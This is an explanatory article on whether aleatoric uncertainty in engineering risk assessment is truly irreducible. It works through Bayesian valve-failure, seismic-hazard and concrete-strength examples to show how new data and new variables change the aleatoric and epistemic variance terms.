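# Aleatoric uncertainty in risk assessment: is it irreducible, and can new data reduce it?

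## What is aleatoric uncertainty, and why do risk analysts call it irreducible?

In engineering, risk assessment estimates what can go wrong with a system, how likely that is, and how much harm would follow. Analysts commonly sort the uncertainty in these estimates into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part they attribute to chance in their model, such as which day a pump will stop or how hard the ground will shake in the next earthquake. The word comes from *alea*, Latin for a game of dice, and engineers often write "aleatory" instead. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, is the part they attribute to missing knowledge, such as the pump's true failure rate or which of two earthquake models is right.

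Analysts usually call epistemic uncertainty reducible, because it should shrink as information comes in, and aleatoric uncertainty irreducible. An engineer who accepts this will spend the research budget on the epistemic part and design to tolerate the aleatoric part. Whether that is wise depends on what "irreducible" means, and authors do not all use the word in the same sense.

### A valve with an unknown failure probability

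Suppose a plant has a valve that must open on command. Engineers call each command a demand, and an analyst models the valve as failing on any one demand with probability p, a fixed parameter of the model. Uncertainty about whether the valve will fail on the next demand is aleatoric, because even an analyst who knew p exactly could not know the outcome in advance. Uncertainty about p itself is epistemic, because p has a single value that the analyst does not know exactly.

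In NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the instructors draw the line in the same place. How many times a safety relief valve operates before it fails goes under "irreducible", and the true value of its failure rate goes under "reducible". They also give industry-wide records for explosive valves, which a small charge drives open: 3 failures in 713 trials. These make a convenient running example, on the simplifying assumption that all the valves share one p. (The instructors themselves warn that pooling data raises confidence about the industry as a whole but not necessarily about a particular plant.)

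Suppose an analyst starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then sees 3 failures in 713 and updates using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The result is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, with a mean of 4/715, or about 0.0056, and 95% of its weight between roughly 0.0015 and 0.012. The analyst therefore knows that the valve is fairly reliable, but the estimate of p is still uncertain by a factor of several.

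The analyst now has a two-layer model. The inner layer describes chance variation. The valve fails with probability p and opens with probability 1 − p, where p is how often such valves fail over a long run of demands. The outer layer is the curve over p, which represents the analyst's ignorance of p's true value. Because p does not change from one demand to the next, the curve shows how strongly the analyst believes in each candidate value. To forecast by simulation, the analyst draws a value of p from the outer curve, draws an outcome using that value, and repeats both draws many thousands of times.

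Variance puts a number on each layer. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its own mean, and it is zero only if the quantity cannot vary. Let Y be 1 if the valve fails on the next demand and 0 if it opens. For a known p the mean of Y is p. With probability p the outcome lies 1 − p above that mean, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). When p is unknown, a standard result called the law of total variance applies:

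Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|p)] + Var(E[Y|p])

E means an average, and the bar means "given". The left side is the predictive variance, the total spread of the analyst's forecast for the next outcome. The term E[Var(Y|p)] is the aleatoric part. It is the chance variation that would remain if p were known, averaged over the outer curve because p is not known. The term Var(E[Y|p]) is the epistemic part. It measures how much the analyst's forecast would differ from one candidate p to another. For the valve, the two terms are the average of p(1 − p) and the variance of p.

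With the explosive-valve figures, the aleatoric term is 0.005555 and the epistemic term is 0.0000078. Only about 0.14% of the predictive variance is epistemic, even though the analyst knows p only loosely, because Y concerns a single yes-or-no event, and a rare failure is hard to predict however well one knows its rate. If the analyst instead forecasts the number of failures over n further demands on valves that share this p, chance variation contributes n times the single-demand aleatoric term, while uncertainty about p contributes n² times the single-demand epistemic term. The epistemic part grows faster because an error in p shifts the failure probability of every demand in the same direction. The two parts are equal at 715 demands. At 1,000, the aleatoric part of the variance is about 5.6 and the epistemic part about 7.8. The aleatoric share therefore depends on which quantity the analyst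 is forecasting.

The usual argument for calling the aleatoric part irreducible follows from this arithmetic. As the number of trials grows, the outer curve narrows towards a spike at the true p and the epistemic term goes to zero, but p(1 − p) remains. Even someone who knows that exactly 56 valves in 10,000 fail can't tell whether the next one will.

The same construction works when the inner layer describes more than a yes-or-no outcome. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, consider a structure that fails when its load exceeds its strength. Strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10; load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If those four numbers are exact, the probability of failure is about 0.0027. Engineers estimate all four from limited data, however, so the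 failure probability is itself uncertain. In the hierarchical version of the model, which has the same two layers as the valve model, more data narrow the outer layer, while the inner layer still describes the scatter in strength and load.

### How the pair entered risk assessment

Risk analysts were splitting uncertainty this way before they settled on the two adjectives. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described risk with a curve that plots each level of damage against the probability of reaching or exceeding it. They noticed that whenever an analyst presented such a curve, someone asked how confident the analyst was in it. The question was contentious at the time. The Lewis Committee's major criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 estimate of nuclear accident risks, concerned the uncertainty of the study's risk curves.

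Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, and it is a hard number even if the trials are only imagined. A probability measures somebody's state of knowledge. Predicting the next toss of a coin takes one number, but predicting the percentage of heads in 10,000 tosses takes a curve that spreads probability over the possible frequencies. The single number is the mean of that curve, and it is not enough to recover the curve. They called this format "probability of frequency". It is the two-layer model, and for the valve, frequency is the inner layer and probability the outer one. Applied to risk as a whole, it replaces the single risk curve with a family of curves. From these a reader can read, for example, the frequency of serious damage that the analyst is 90% sure the true frequency does not exceed.

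Kaplan and Garrick did not use the terms "aleatory" or "epistemic", and they did not claim that the frequency part is irreducible. Their discussion of learning is about the outer layer. Their example is a power plant's rate of turbine trips, which the analyst estimates by combining the plant's own record with the records of similar plants.

In a 1990 *Science* article on the concept of probability in safety assessments, the engineer George Apostolakis treated rival models as competing hypotheses. Ignorance about which model is right can then go into the outer layer, alongside ignorance about p.

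By 1996 the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was established enough for the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* to give it a special issue, though the contributors disagreed about it. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, described six levels of sophistication in treating uncertainty. Stephen Hora argued for care in separating the two kinds. According to PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, he showed that how an analyst separates them when questioning experts can strongly influence the later assessment. Parry (1996), in *The characterization of uncertainty in Probabilistic Risk Assessments of complex systems*, thought that whether an event must be described with both kinds depends as much on how the analyst chooses to model it as on the event. Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, was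 the most sceptical. He wrote that at a basic level "uncertainty is uncertainty", and he preferred tackling the underlying modelling questions directly to classifying types of uncertainty.

Terminology still varied that year. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how analysts of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for nuclear waste, separated "stochastic" uncertainty about what might disturb the site over 10,000 years from "subjective" uncertainty about the inputs to their calculations. Health risk analysts use their own terms, "variability" and "uncertainty".

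Earthquake analysts did much to establish the terms. In the 1980s two large studies, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Electric Power Research Institute, estimated the earthquake shaking to expect at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Both produced hazard curves, which plot the yearly rate at which earthquakes exceed each level of shaking at a site. For most sites the two studies' average curves differed significantly, and nobody could fully explain why. The sponsors then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members included Apostolakis. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee's guidance, made separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty central to the method. The committee chose those two words because the alternatives were ambiguous;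 some earlier authors had used "uncertainty" to mean only the epistemic kind.

In an example from the committee's guidance, an analyst thinks that damaging events arrive at a rate of either one per hundred years, with probability 0.4, or one per thousand years, with probability 0.6. The chance of no event in 50 years is then 61% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower. These percentages reflect chance, whereas the 0.4 and 0.6 reflect the analyst's ignorance of the true rate. The weighted average is 81%, but Budnitz and colleagues advise against giving a decision maker only the average when the epistemic uncertainty is very large, because it doesn't show how far apart the two possibilities are.

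### Irreducible by what?

The valve arithmetic supports only the claim that watching more valves succeed or fail will not remove the chance variation. The word "irreducible" is broader, and readers can take it in at least four ways.

- More data of the same kind will not reduce it. Fire another thousand valves, record only whether each one opened, and p becomes sharper while the next valve stays a gamble. This is the same-kind reading.
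- No data of any kind will reduce it. X-ray the charge, look up its age, test the firing circuit, and the forecast for that valve gets no tighter. This is the any-data reading.
- The analyst does not foresee reducing it. An X-ray might help, but nobody on the project has the money for one or a model that could use the picture, so the analyst puts the remaining scatter down to chance. This is the foresight reading.
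- Nothing could reduce it, even in principle. Two valves identical in every physical respect, and fired in identical conditions, could still behave differently. This is the in-principle reading.

The in-principle reading is the strongest. It implies the any-data reading, which in turn implies the same-kind reading, but the reverse implications do not hold. For example, a valve could be deterministic and still satisfy the any-data reading if no instrument could measure the details that decide its behaviour without setting off the charge. The foresight reading is about an analyst at a given time, so it can stop being true when someone funds the X-ray.

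The SSHAC guidance supports all four. Budnitz and colleagues imagine having thousands of years of earthquake records and ground-motion recordings at one site. They say epistemic uncertainty would then fall nearly to zero, but a forecast of the strongest shaking in the coming year would still be subject to aleatoric uncertainty. This is the same-kind reading, because the imagined information is a very long run of the usual records. They later explain that, "for a given model", aleatoric uncertainty remains even with perfect information about the parameters, and that it cannot be removed without changing the model. An analyst who holds the model fixed therefore excludes, by assumption, any information the model cannot represent.

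The committee's formal definition, in the introduction, is more practical and describes aleatoric uncertainties as those that "for all practical purposes" nobody can know in detail or reduce. The committee concedes that more elaborate models or further study might partly reduce some of them, but says that for its purposes it will give up that hope. This is the foresight reading, and it resembles the definition that the structural engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen later made standard, in which the label depends on whether the modeller sees a prospect of reducing the uncertainty.

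The glossary, however, defines aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty inherent in a random phenomenon, which more data or additional information cannot "in principle" reduce. Read literally, this covers any data, and the reference to inherent randomness suggests the in-principle reading. This is hard to reconcile with the concession in the introduction. The introduction is probably the better guide to what the committee thought, because the committee gives reasons for its wording there but not in the glossary, though someone who wants a quick definition will go to the glossary.

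The strong version is also the one that has spread. A US National Research Council panel, reviewing the guidance in the Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty*, restated the definition without the practical qualifier, saying that aleatoric uncertainty "cannot be reduced by further study" because it expresses the inherent variability of a phenomenon. "Further study" includes new measurements as well as longer records, so this definition implies that no data of any kind can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The panel relied little on the definition, and went on to judge the classification ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately epistemic.

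Later engineering definitions mostly follow the same pattern. *On the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty and its implications* (Aguirre, Sallak and colleagues, 2013) reports that the distinction is widely accepted in reliability and risk analysis, and that aleatoric uncertainty is "considered irreducible" because natural variability causes it. This describes a convention but doesn't specify what kind of information fails to reduce the uncertainty. NAFEMS (2022), an association for engineering simulation, more definitely defines reducible uncertainty as the kind that more "data, observations, or information" can reduce. It contrasts this with irreducible uncertainty, which implies that none of these would reduce the aleatoric part. *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, from a University of Waterloo risk group, describes aleatoric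 uncertainty as random heterogeneity in a population. It says that nobody can reduce this uncertainty, whereas further measurement or study may reduce the epistemic kind. This contrast also suggests that no data of any kind would help. That is right in the sense that measuring a population does not make its members more alike, but measuring one member may still make an analyst less unsure about that member.

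Li and colleagues make the most emphatic recent statement. They define aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the structure and say that it stays unchanged "no matter how much data we manage to collect". Taken literally, this means that no data of any kind can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, or change it at all. In their example, engineers estimate the long-term statistics of wind loads from past records, and more records give a better understanding of the random load. This example involves only more of the same observations, so it supports only the narrower claim that more data of the same kind cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Li and colleagues most plausibly mean that the true scatter of the wind does not depend on how long anyone has watched it. That is a different claim from saying that the aleatoric figure in an engineer's calculation will stay the same.

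The NRC instructors call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" without giving a reason. Their relief-valve example requires only that more data of the same kind can't reduce it. They add that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the analyst's "model of the world", a phrase the SSHAC committee also uses.

To find an explicit statement that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible in principle, one has to look outside engineering. The 2019 blog post *aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* quotes an article on uncertainty about facts and science, in which aleatoric uncertainty arises from "fundamental indeterminacy or randomness in the world". The article's examples are uncertain economic forecasts, climate models and actuarial survival curves, which fit the definition poorly. A survival curve gives the share of a group still alive at each age and treats the date of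 any one member's death as chance. But life insurers ask applicants whether they smoke because the answer can improve the forecast.

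## What do more data of the same kind do to aleatoric uncertainty?

We can use the valve model to test whether more data of the same kind reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but the answer depends on whether the term means the actual scatter of the outcomes or a number in someone's calculation.

The true spread of the valve's outcomes is p(1 − p), where p is its true failure probability. An analyst who doesn't know p can't compute this, but can estimate it with the aleatoric term, E[p(1 − p)]. That estimate is only as good as the outer curve, the analyst's probability distribution for p. The epistemic term, Var(p), measures how uncertain the analyst still is about p, and so about the true spread.

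Testing the valve again doesn't change the true spread of outcomes, unless the tests wear the valve out. More tests move the estimate of that spread up or down. They usually narrow the distribution over p, though a surprising result can widen it.

### Ten demands, then a hundred

Suppose an analyst is assessing a new type of valve. Based on similar designs, the analyst expects about one failure in ten demands, but isn't very confident in that figure. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to express this. It is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, with a shape set by two positive numbers, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1), the starting point for the explosive valves, is flat. Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 0.1 and a long tail towards higher failure probabilities.

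Updating a Beta(a, b) distribution by Bayes' theorem adds one to a for each failure and one to b for each success. The sum t = a + b therefore measures how much evidence the distribution represents, and the evidence in Beta(1, 9) is equivalent to ten demands.

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give exact formulas for both terms in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. They forecast whether an AI system will pass the next item on a test, a yes-or-no question like the one about the valve.

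Aleatoric term: E[p(1 − p)] = ab / [t(t + 1)]

Epistemic term: Var(p) = ab / [t²(t + 1)]

The aleatoric term is always t times the epistemic term. (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, derive the same split, but their printed aleatoric formula lacks a factor of a + b in the denominator.) For the new valve the formulas give:

| What the analyst has seen | Curve over p | Mean of p | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
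|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Beta(1, 9) | 0.100 | 0.0818 | 0.0082 |
| 10 demands, no failures | Beta(1, 19) | 0.050 | 0.0452 | 0.0023 |
| 10 demands, 4 failures | Beta(5, 15) | 0.250 | 0.1786 | 0.0089 |
| 100 demands, 40 failures | Beta(41, 69) | 0.373 | 0.2317 | 0.0021 |

Suppose the valve fails on 40% of demands. The true variance of its outcome is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and testing doesn't change it. The analyst's initial estimate of 0.0818 was about a third of that. The estimate more than doubles after 4 failures in 10 demands, and comes close to 0.24 after 40 failures in 100.

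The same valve could also open ten times in a row, although with p = 0.4 that happens only about six times in a thousand. The analyst's aleatoric term would then fall by 45%. An engineer who compared the two figures might report that testing had reduced the aleatoric uncertainty, but only the estimate would have fallen, because the valve's p would still be 0.4.

The epistemic term also rises after four failures in ten, from 0.0082 to 0.0089, even though the analyst now has twice as much evidence. The term equals m(1 − m)/(t + 1), where m is the mean of the curve. Ten more demands raise t + 1 from 11 to 21, which on its own would nearly halve the term. But the failures also move m from 0.1 to 0.25, which more than doubles m(1 − m), from 0.09 to 0.1875. As Ergun and colleagues point out, an unexpected outcome can raise the term by pulling the mean towards one half. The term can't keep rising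 for long, because m(1 − m) is never more than a quarter. The term therefore can't exceed 1/[4(t + 1)], which falls with every demand.

Cook (2026) writes in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* that surprising data can increase the variance of a Beta curve. A reader's comment on *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives an example. If an analyst starts with a flat curve and observes three successes, then three failures, the variance of p is 0.0267 after the successes and 0.0278 after all six trials. The same reader notes that the variance never rises above that of the flat curve, so how far it can rise depends on the starting curve.

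### What the analyst should expect before testing

The analyst can't know in advance which row of the table will come true, but the Beta(1, 9) curve gives a probability for each result. For ten demands, the probability of no failures is 47%, and the probability of four or more is 5.4%. If the analyst knew that p was exactly 0.1, these would be 35% and 1.3%. Not knowing p makes both extremes more likely. The US National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also shows this effect, with uncertainty about the probability of a threat raising the chance of 0 or 1 events in 20 years and the chance of 7 or more.

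Any failure at all in the ten demands will raise the aleatoric term, and only a clean run will lower it. Weight each possible value by its probability, though, and the average is 0.0818, exactly where the analyst started. A single demand shows this with less arithmetic. With probability 0.1 the valve fails and the aleatoric term becomes 0.1364; with probability 0.9 it opens and the term becomes 0.0758. The weighted average is again 0.0818. In general,

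E[ E[p(1 − p) | data] ] = E[p(1 − p)]

where the outer average on the left runs over the data that might arrive. If the analyst could foresee that testing would push the estimate up on average, the present estimate would be too low by the analyst's own reckoning, and the analyst should raise it now. The sum is the same however many demands the analyst plans.

For the epistemic term, the law of total variance does the work, applied this time to p instead of to the next outcome:

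Var(p) = E[Var(p | data)] + Var(E[p | data])

The left side is the epistemic term today. On the right, E[Var(p | data)] is the expected epistemic term after testing, and Var(E[p | data]) measures how much the test is likely to move the estimate of p. A variance can't be negative, so the expected epistemic term can't be larger than today's. It stays the same only if no result could change the estimate of p.

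For the new valve, one more demand raises the epistemic term to 0.0124 if the valve fails and lowers it to 0.0069 if it opens, for an average of 0.0074. That average is 10/11 of the starting value, which matches the general factor t/(t + 1) that Ergun and colleagues derive. Ten demands halve the term on average, to 0.0041, but it rises in the 5.4% of cases with four or more failures.

The inequality holds well beyond Beta curves. *Distill-Belief* (2026) uses it to justify a stopping rule for a system that takes successive measurements to locate the source of a physical field. A single noisy reading can widen the system's uncertainty about the source, but a reading narrows it on average, so it is sensible to stop once the spread is small enough.

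This is the strongest argument for the same-kind reading. The analyst expects more demands to reduce predictive variance only by reducing the epistemic term, with the aleatoric term unchanged. So nobody can plan to reduce the aleatoric term by testing more valves.

But that average is over the results the analyst thinks likely, and the analyst may be wrong about those. If p is really 0.4, ten demands will on average raise the aleatoric term to 0.173, about double its starting value, and the epistemic term to 0.0086. Someone who knew the true p could predict both increases, but the analyst could not.

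*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) builds this gap into its definitions. It distinguishes between how much data from the real source would reduce uncertainty, on average, and how much a model predicts uncertainty would fall when it simulates its own future data. On this account, the usual aleatoric term estimates the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, and the estimate can be poor when there are few data.

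Machine-learning tests in *JUCAL* (2026) fit this picture. More training observations clearly reduced the estimated epistemic uncertainty. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose in some cases and fell in others, but rose on average. The paper's explanation is that the early estimates were imprecise, and that more observations don't affect the true aleatoric uncertainty. Imprecision alone would not raise the average, so the early estimates were probably also too low, like the analyst's estimate for the 40% valve.

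### When the scatter itself is an estimate

In one common model, more data don't change the aleatoric term. Suppose the strength of a batch of steel bars follows a normal distribution, and the engineer knows its standard deviation, 10, but not its mean. Before any tests, the engineer's uncertainty about the mean is also normal, with a standard deviation of 10. From the formulas in Chaudhuri and colleagues, the aleatoric term is 10² = 100 however many bars are tested. The epistemic term starts at 100 and falls to 10 after nine tests and to 1 after 99. Cook (2026) notes in *Posterior variance* that, in this model, every new data point lowers the variance of the estimated mean, however surprising the point is.

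The aleatoric term stays constant because the engineer assumed that the standard deviation was known, which leaves nothing to learn about the scatter. Chaudhuri and colleagues also work through the case where the engineer must learn both the mean and the standard deviation. The aleatoric term is then an estimate that changes with the data.

As with the valve, new data can change the aleatoric term for counts of events. Analysts usually model counts with a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average rate, so any change in the estimated rate changes the aleatoric term by the same amount. If an analyst's starting curve is equivalent to a record of one pump stoppage in ten years, the aleatoric term for the coming year is 0.1 and the epistemic term is 0.01. If the pump then stops three times that year, the terms for the following year are 0.36 and 0.033.

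In structural engineering, the estimated scatter can matter more than the estimated mean. In an example from Li and colleagues, load and strength are both normally distributed. The safety margin, strength minus load, has a mean of 50 − 20 = 30 and a variance of 10² + 4² = 116, so its standard deviation is 10.8. The structure fails if the margin is below zero, which is 2.79 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of failure is 0.00267.

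If further strength tests show that the standard deviation of strength is 12 instead of 10, the variance of the margin becomes 144 + 16 = 160, zero is only 2.37 standard deviations from the mean, and the failure probability rises to about 0.0089. More data of the same kind have then more than tripled the calculated risk. If the tests show 8 instead, the probability falls to about 0.0004. With the standard deviation of 12, the structure is no weaker than it was, since its strength varied that much all along, but the engineer who was using 10 had underestimated the chance variation and therefore the risk.

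The same thing can happen in election forecasting. Another comment on *Adding more information can make the variance go up* describes models in which public opinion drifts from day to day. One more poll usually makes the forecast for election day more certain. But if the poll shows that opinion is more volatile than previously estimated, the forecast can become less certain, because opinion could move further before the vote.

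Li and colleagues then treat all four numbers in their example as uncertain. They give each one an outer curve with the original value as its mean and a fifth of that value as its standard deviation. Averaged over those curves, the failure probability is 0.022, about eight times the figure for exact values, because some possible combinations are much worse than the central one. Next, they add five pairs of measurements, with strengths between 40 and 47 and loads between 25 and 36. The measured strengths average 43.6 and the loads 31, a gap of 12.6, while the engineer had expected 30.

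Li and colleagues report that these five additional measurements reduced the epistemic uncertainty about the failure probability and narrowed its intervals. The standard deviation of the failure probability divided by its mean fell from 2.174 to 0.814. The 95% interval did narrow in relative terms, since its upper end was millions of times larger than its lower end before the update and about 63 times larger afterward. In absolute terms, however, it widened from roughly 0–0.162 to 0.004–0.236. Whether the measurements reduced the uncertainty therefore depends on how one measures it, and an engineer concerned mainly with the worst plausible case would see that the upper end had risen.

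### Information that adds uncertainty

In an appendix on types of uncertainty in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies committee warns that "more or better information does not necessarily reduce uncertainties" and may increase them. The committee thinks research can increase or reduce epistemic uncertainty, and it applies the same caution to aleatoric uncertainty.

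The committee's example is a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. Even with a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, chance determines whether a false alarm occurs on a given day. If that chance makes a decision difficult, the committee recommends further tests of the sensors, which "may reduce or increase" the uncertainty. In terms of the valve model, the uncertainty here is the estimate of the true spread. An analyst who put the false-alarm rate at 1% of days and then measured 5% would have to raise the aleatoric term from about 0.010 to 0.048.

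The committee's main remedy, however, is to switch to a more reliable detector or an independent one. This changes the true spread by changing the equipment, and it requires no new information. The appendix contrasts a sensor, which can be improved, with dice, which can't be changed without cheating. Engineers who say they have "reduced aleatoric uncertainty" often mean this kind of improvement. It isn't a counterexample to the irreducibility claim, which concerns what can be learned about a given system.

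The committee also notes that uncertainty can rise because new information reveals sources of uncertainty that nobody had recognised. The averaging argument does not cover this case, because the proof that the expected epistemic term can't rise compares curves over p within one model and assumes that the model is right. If a long test record shows that the valve's failures come in runs, the analyst has to give up the assumption that p is the same on every demand, and the replacement model may well have a wider outer layer than the old one. Ergun and colleagues similarly warn that, with their own formulas, a narrow curve over the success rate does not guarantee accurate forecasts if test items differ in difficulty or outcomes depend on one another.

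### Better forecasts from a larger variance

A rise in the analyst's stated uncertainty can look like a reason not to collect the data. It isn't one, because the analyst's forecasts generally improve even while the variances go up. Score a forecast by the squared difference between the probability q that the analyst gave to failure and what happened, counting 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If the true failure probability is p, the average score is

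E[(q − Y)²] = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The part p(1 − p) is the true spread, and (q − p)² is the penalty for getting p wrong. For the 40% valve, the analyst first forecasts 0.1 and claims a predictive variance of 0.09, but the real average score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. After 100 demands with 40 failures, the forecast is 0.373, the predictive variance has risen to 0.234, and the real score has fallen to 0.241. The analyst now makes better predictions. The reported uncertainty has more than doubled because the initial figure of 0.09 was too small.

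More demands would bring the score closer to 0.24 but not below it. Ergun and colleagues found what looks like the same kind of floor in real data. For each of 79 pairings of an AI system with a test, they revealed up to 31 pass-or-fail results, used them to update a Beta distribution that began with the weight of only two observations, and scored its forecasts on other items from the same test. With no results revealed, the average score was 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of one half would get. The score fell to 0.223 after one result, 0.187 after seven, 0.178 after fifteen and 0.174 after thirty-one. The last sixteen results improved it by only 0.004, while the first had improved it by 0.030. The model gives every item in a test the same chance of success, so its forecasts don't distinguish easy items from hard ones, however many results are added.

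## What does measuring a new variable do to aleatoric uncertainty?

Ergun and colleagues might have improved their forecasts more by also recording how hard each test item was than by collecting any number of extra results. Difficulty would have been a new variable, meaning a measured quantity that their model had left out. A new variable can sometimes reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as a pile of concrete specimens shows, so the any-data reading of "irreducible", on which no new variable can do this, is false as a general claim.

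### Two plants, one stockpile

An engineer wants to forecast the compressive strength of a specimen. Half the specimens in the stockpile come from a plant whose concrete has a mean strength of 40 megapascals (MPa), and half from a plant with a mean of 60 MPa. Strength within each plant is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 MPa. The engineer has tested thousands of specimens, so epistemic uncertainty is negligible, but the test records don't show which plant made each specimen.

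In those records, strength has a mean of 50 MPa and a variance of 125 MPa². Scatter within the plants accounts for 25 MPa² of the variance, and the other 100 MPa² arises because each plant's mean lies 10 MPa from the overall mean. Another thousand tests of the same kind will not lower the variance, but reading the plant's name off the delivery note lowers it to 25 MPa², which reduces the standard deviation of the forecast from 11.2 to 5 MPa.

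Knowing the plant also changes the risk estimate. If a job needs at least 35 MPa, 7.9% of the stockpile falls short. The share is 15.9% for the weaker plant and about 3 in ten million for the stronger one.

The general result is an inequality. Let Y be the outcome, X whatever the model already includes, and Z the new variable. Then

E[Var(Y|X,Z)] ≤ E[Var(Y|X)]

To see why, apply the law of total variance among cases that share the same X:

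Var(Y|X) = E[Var(Y|X,Z) | X] + Var(E[Y|X,Z] | X)

The last term measures how much the forecast of Y varies with Z. It is a variance, so it can't be negative, and averaging both sides over X gives the inequality. It is also the amount that measuring Z removes. In the concrete example, there is no X, Z is the plant, and the term is 100.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that an extra variable never raises a forecast's average squared error, and leaves it unchanged only if the forecast is the same with and without the variable. Their proof assumes "ideal" forecasts, which come from a correctly specified model. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) states a parallel result for entropy, another measure of uncertainty. In its examples, a photograph and a location are enough to identify one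 insect, while another requires three types of data.

Real concrete behaves somewhat like the invented stockpile. JCSS's *Concrete Properties*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, states that concrete varies with the production unit, the site and the construction period. It therefore gives each job its own mean and standard deviation, and treats both as uncertain. For common grades of ready-mixed concrete, its default estimate of a job's mean has the weight of only three tests. On those figures, uncertainty about the job's mean accounts for about a quarter of the variance in log strength, and scatter within the job accounts for the rest. Testing the job's own concrete could remove at most that quarter, compared with four-fifths for the stockpile. Earthquake analysts made a similar gain when they stopped pooling recordings from different places.

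A defender of the irreducibility claim can reply that the delivery note doesn't make the stockpile any more uniform. An engineer who must design a building before anyone has chosen the supplier should indeed use the 125, but one who is about to load a particular specimen should use the 25.

The other reply is that the 100 was never aleatoric. Under the foresight definition in Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), it becomes epistemic as soon as the engineer thinks of checking delivery notes. This preserves the claim that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible, but only by reclassifying as epistemic whatever turns out to be reducible. An engineer who has not yet thought of delivery notes will still report an aleatoric variance of 125, and will be wrong to conclude that no measurement could reduce it.

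### Some cases become less certain

The inequality concerns an average, so measuring a new variable can still raise the variance for a particular case. Suppose both plants have a mean of 50 MPa, but one has a standard deviation of 5 MPa and the other 15 MPa. The stockpile's variance is again 125, the average of 25 and 225. Because the means are equal, learning which plant each specimen came from leaves the average variance at 125. For a specimen from the second plant, however, the variance rises to 225.

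Learning the plant's name leaves the average variance unchanged, but it changes the chance that strength falls below 35 MPa from 8.0% for the stockpile as a whole to 0.13% for the first plant or 15.9% for the second. Holzmann and Eulert's results also show that, when the whole predicted distribution is scored instead of only its mean, a new variable improves the forecast unless it is independent of the outcome given what the forecaster already knows. Strength is not independent of the plant here, so the name improves the forecast.

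The average variance can also fall while some cases become much harder to predict. Suppose that 56 in every 10,000 of the explosive valves discussed earlier fail, and that an X-ray shows a cracked charge in 100 of them, of which 50 fail. (Both X-ray figures are invented.) Then only 6 of the other 9,900 fail. The average variance drops from 0.0056 to 0.0031, a cut of 44%, but the variance for a cracked valve rises to 0.25, the same as for a coin toss. *JUCAL* gives a similar example, in which a 1,000-square-foot apartment listed at $10 million looks almost certain not to sell until one learns that it is a Park Avenue penthouse, which makes a sale much more likely.

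In all these cases the engineer would still want the information, because the forecast for a cracked valve is much closer to the truth than before, even though it is less certain.

### What an irrelevant label costs

So far the engineer has had unlimited data. With little data, a new variable can make forecasts worse, because it divides the data into smaller groups.

Suppose the engineer has only 20 specimens, all from one source, with a variance in strength of 125. The engineer estimates the mean strength by averaging them. The variance of that estimate, the epistemic term, is 125/20 = 6.25, so the predictive variance is 125 + 6.25 = 131.25. Now suppose the engineer sorts the specimens by the colour of their delivery lorry, and there are ten colours with two specimens each. If the engineer estimates a separate mean for each colour, the epistemic term rises to 125/2 = 62.5. The aleatoric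 term is still 125 because colour is unrelated to strength, so the predictive variance rises to 125 + 62.5 = 187.5.

This doesn't contradict the inequality, which concerns the true variances given X and Z, whereas the engineer has to estimate a mean for every value of Z. A useful label can easily remove more variance than estimating the extra means adds. If the 20 specimens came from the 40 and 60 MPa plants, ten from each, sorting them by plant would give a predictive variance of 25 + 2.5 = 27.5. With 20 specimens, a ten-value label is worth using only if it removes roughly 30% of the variance. With 2,000 specimens, removing 0.5% would be enough.

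An engineer can also avoid most of this drawback by starting each group's estimate from the overall figure. The JCSS chapter does something like this for the effects of placing and curing concrete on site. It gives its general figures the weight of ten tests and updates them with measurements from the job. The estimate for a group with two specimens then stays close to the overall figure unless its results are very unusual.

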